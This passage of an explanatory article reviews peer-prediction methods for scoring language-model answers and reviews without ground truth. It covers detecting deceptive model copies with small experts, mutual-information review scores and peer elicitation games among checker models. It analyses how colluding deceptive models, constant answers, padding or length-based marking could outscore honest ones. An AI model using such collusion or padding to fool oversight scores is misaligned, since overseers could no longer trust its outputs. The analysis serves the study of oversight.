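Qiu and colleagues report that the method works better on questions that need reasoning than on those that need knowledge. They also found that it detects deception better in scientific subjects, where they suspect models' prior beliefs differ less.

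Those correlations use averages over whole subjects. The researchers also compared peer prediction with direct judging on single answers, using experts and judges of different sizes and participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the correlation between an answer's score and whether the answer was correct.

| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct judging |
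|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 billion | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues point out that even a good score correlates only weakly with a right-or-wrong label. That explains why the correlations are small, but not why the correlation for the largest expert is negative. With that expert, wrong answers tended to score higher than correct ones.

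They explain the advantage of small experts by comparing the expert to a juror and the source to an informant. A juror who can work out the case alone learns little from the informant, but one who can't must rely on the testimony, so an honest informant helps a lot and a dishonest one does a lot of damage. The gap between the scores of honest and dishonest sources therefore widens as the expert gets weaker.

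Tests with honest and deceptive copies of the same model broadly supported this. Direct judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked at a size ratio of over 100. The same trend appeared with a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback, without being instructed to deceive.

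The trend is not smooth, though. When the participants were two copies of Qwen2.5-7B and the expert came from the same family, the honest copy outscored the deceptive one on 80 per cent of questions with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert, 44 per cent with a 3-billion one, and 74 per cent with a 7-billion one. So a developer can't simply pick a small expert and trust it. Qiu and colleagues suggest trying several experts on a few questions with known answers, which brings back a little verification, as spot checks do.

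### When most participants deceive

Honest answers resemble each other, so the scores might favour whatever most participants say. Qiu and colleagues tested this with an honest and a deceptive version of each of three models. Small experts still did better than large ones at telling honest answers from deceptive ones.

A more direct test used four copies of Llama-3.1-8B and varied how many were deceptive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive copy scored lower than the honest ones. When two or three copies were deceptive, they scored higher than the honest ones.

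An expert with 0.36 billion parameters did better. Its scores still favoured the honest copies when half of the participants were deceptive, but the results were mixed when three of the four were. The researchers also compared each participant's score with what it would have earned by changing its own behaviour while the others stayed the same. With this expert, honesty scored higher overall in every mixture, so even a participant whose peers were all deceptive would usually have gained by being honest.

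The deceptive copies were all instructed to give false but convincing answers, but they did not agree on which false answer to give. A group that coordinated on the same false answer might predict one another much better. Qiu and colleagues say their theorems cover only participants who deceive alone, and that protection against collusion needs further research.

### What constant answers would earn

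None of these experiments included participants that gave the same answer to every question or padded their answers. The running numerical example allows a rough check of constant answers, though this calculation does not come from Qiu and colleagues.

Suppose first that the expert's probabilities stay fixed at the values for honest graders. The expert assigns a probability of 0.55 to a mark of 1 before seeing the source's mark, and 0.727 after seeing a 1 from the source. If both graders always report 1, each scores ln(0.727/0.55) = 0.28 nats every time, while honest graders average 0.08. Always reporting 1 is also a strict equilibrium, because a grader who reports 2 while the other reports 1 scores −0.50.

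Suppose instead that the expert has fully adapted to graders who always report 1. It assigns 100% probability to a 1 before it sees the source's mark. The mark can't raise that probability, so constant answers earn zero.

| What both graders do | Expert frozen at honest probabilities | Expert fully adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Report truthfully | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Always report 1 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Always report 2 | 0.39 | 0 |
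| Swap 1 and 2 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Mark by length, which the expert doesn't notice | 0.34 | 0.69 |

The actual method falls somewhere between the two columns because its prompt includes three earlier questions. The expert could notice from them that Alice and Bob always say the same thing, but three examples may not be enough. If the expert initially assigns a 1 per cent probability to both students always answering 1, otherwise expects honest answers, and updates by Bayes' rule, then after three questions on which both answered 1, a constant answer scores 0.31, slightly more than with frozen probabilities.

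This happens because the prompt with Alice's answers shows seven 1s, while the other shows only Bob's three. The extra evidence makes the expert's suspicion grow faster, and Alice gets the credit for the resulting increase in the forecast. Under these assumptions, the prompt would need eleven earlier questions before constant answers earned less than honest ones. If the expert started with a suspicion of 50 per cent, three would be enough.

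A real language model may pick up a repeated answer much faster than this, especially if the wording is identical. Developers could test this by adding participants that always give the same answer and checking their scores.

Marking by length is harder to catch. An expert that has learned only that the two marks always match still gives 1 and 2 equal probability before it sees the source's mark. Seeing that mark makes it certain of the other, so each grader earns ln 2 = 0.69. If the expert had also learned how the marks depend on length, it would predict the mark from the essay itself, and the graders would earn nothing. A weak expert may therefore help against lone deceivers but be less able to detect what colluders are coordinating on.

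### Scoring written reviews

*Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* applied peer prediction to reviews written by people before Qiu and colleagues applied it to models. A review's score is the logarithm of the probability that a language model assigns to another person's review after reading the first. This is the original peer prediction method with a logarithmic scoring rule, except that the language model supplies the probabilities. A second version also gives the model a synopsis, such as a paper's abstract, so a review that only repeats the abstract adds nothing to the forecast.

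Shared style can also make one review predictive of another, so a language model rewrites both reviews as summaries in a standard format before scoring. If the model's forecasts are close to the true probabilities, careful, honest reviewing is provably approximately a best response to a careful, honest peer.

The researchers tested the scores on reviews of 300 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and of 1,000 restaurants on Yelp. Average scores fell when they deleted every other sentence of a review or replaced it with a review of something else. Replacing human reviews of the papers with ones by GPT-4 lowered the average score by 2.9 points without the abstract and by 5.4 points with it.

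Individual scores varied so much that these averages are a poor guide to any one review. The changes in score were roughly normally distributed, with standard deviations of 20.5 and 14.7 points. Given these averages and standard deviations, the human review would outscore GPT-4's about 56 per cent of the time without the abstract and 64 per cent with it.

Each test changed one review and kept the peer's original human review, so the experiments covered a single careless reviewer but not uniform reviews, padding or collusion. The researchers say they have not studied more sophisticated manipulation.

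Uniform reviews are a particular concern because this score, unlike Qiu and colleagues' score, doesn't subtract the probability of the peer's review without the source's review. That probability doesn't depend on what the reviewer writes, so leaving it out doesn't affect the incentives of someone acting alone, but it does affect how the equilibria compare. In the numerical example, honest graders average −0.61 under the logarithmic score, and graders who always report 1 earn −0.32 if the probabilities are frozen. If the model adapts, they earn zero, the highest possible score. Reviewers who all wrote "Good paper" would likewise make one another's reviews very easy to predict, and giving the model the abstract wouldn't prevent this.

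### Padding and machine-written reviews

*Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2024) does subtract that probability. Its score estimates the mutual information between a model's review and a human one, and a second version again conditions on the abstract. The human review doesn't have to be especially good. In theory, a less informative review can't score higher on average than a more informative one, except through errors in the language model's probabilities.

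Xu and colleagues altered one review for each of 300 ICLR papers and compared their scores with ratings from GPT-4o. The table gives the average change, measured in standard deviations.

| Change to the review | Mutual information | Mutual information, given the abstract | Rating by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete every other sentence | −0.40 | −0.41 | −1.29 |
| Delete every other sentence and have GPT-4o fill the gaps | −0.31 | −0.21 | −0.42 |
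| Replace it with a review based only on the abstract | −0.19 | −0.57 | +0.72 |
| Have GPT-4o rephrase it | −0.06 | −0.05 | +0.19 |
| Add the same meaningless sentences to every review | −0.06 | −0.07 | +0.11 |

Padding therefore raised GPT-4o's ratings but not the mutual-information scores. This difference may be partly due to the rewriting step, which can remove filler before scoring. GPT-4o's ratings did better in two other respects. They fell the most when reviews lost half their sentences, and their correlation with an instructor's grades for about 180 student reviews was slightly higher, at 0.54 compared with 0.48 for the version of the mutual-information score that uses the abstract.

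The altered reviews were again compared with human ones, so these tests don't cover padding or uniform answers on both sides. Xu and colleagues warn that if every reviewer submitted text from GPT-4o, their method might unfairly rank GPT-4o first. The model's habits would then be an easy signal, letting reviews predict one another without independent judgement of the paper.

The ranking can also depend on what the developer conditions on. Several large models outscored the average human reviewer under both versions of the score. When Xu and colleagues also conditioned on the strengths and weaknesses that each paper's authors had stated in it, human reviewers scored higher than the models. The researchers suggest that models repeat many of the authors' points, which people often leave out to save time.

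### Models that check one another

The determinant mechanism needs only a few tasks and no probabilities from an expert. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses it to reward models for checking answers. One model, the generator, answers questions, and three others each judge whether an answer is correct. The scoring rule splits a batch of questions into two sets, tabulates how often each combination of two checkers' judgements occurs in each set, and multiplies the determinants of the two tables. An algorithm then shifts each checker's probabilities towards judgements that score higher, without changing the models' parameters. The majority judgement becomes the label that the generator has to match.

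Chen and colleagues used models with about 7 billion parameters, eight questions per batch and ten rounds of adjustment. They compared the resulting majority votes with those from four other ways of ranking answers. ARC consists of school science questions, and MMLU consists of exam questions from many subjects.

| Test | Best alternative, accuracy (%) | Peer elicitation game, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
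| ARC-Easy | 88.6 | 91.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 78.0 | 87.0 |
| MMLU | 60.0 | 70.7 |
| GPQA | 18.1 | 22.5 |

The gains on ARC-Challenge and MMLU are large. The GPQA result is less impressive than it looks, because guessing at random among each question's four options would score 25 per cent.

The checkers' individual accuracies on MMLU also converged, from 42, 46 and 63 per cent at the start to between 68 and 69 per cent at the end. The weaker models evidently gained from the exchange. But if the three now also share more of their mistakes, their agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right.

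Chen and colleagues describe the truthful equilibrium as unique and prove that the checkers converge to it. But they analyse only strategies close to honesty, so their results don't cover the mechanism's uninformative equilibria. If all three checkers call every answer correct, none of them can earn anything by changing alone, so the algorithm leaves their strategies unchanged.

The main experiments don't include constant or colluding checkers. Checkers can't pad their reports, because each judgement is only "correct" or "incorrect". Chen and colleagues argue that the checkers' reports are independent given the truth because the models run separately. This prevents the models from communicating, but they can still make the same errors. Checkers that all mistook long answers for correct ones would still earn money, just as graders who mark by length do.
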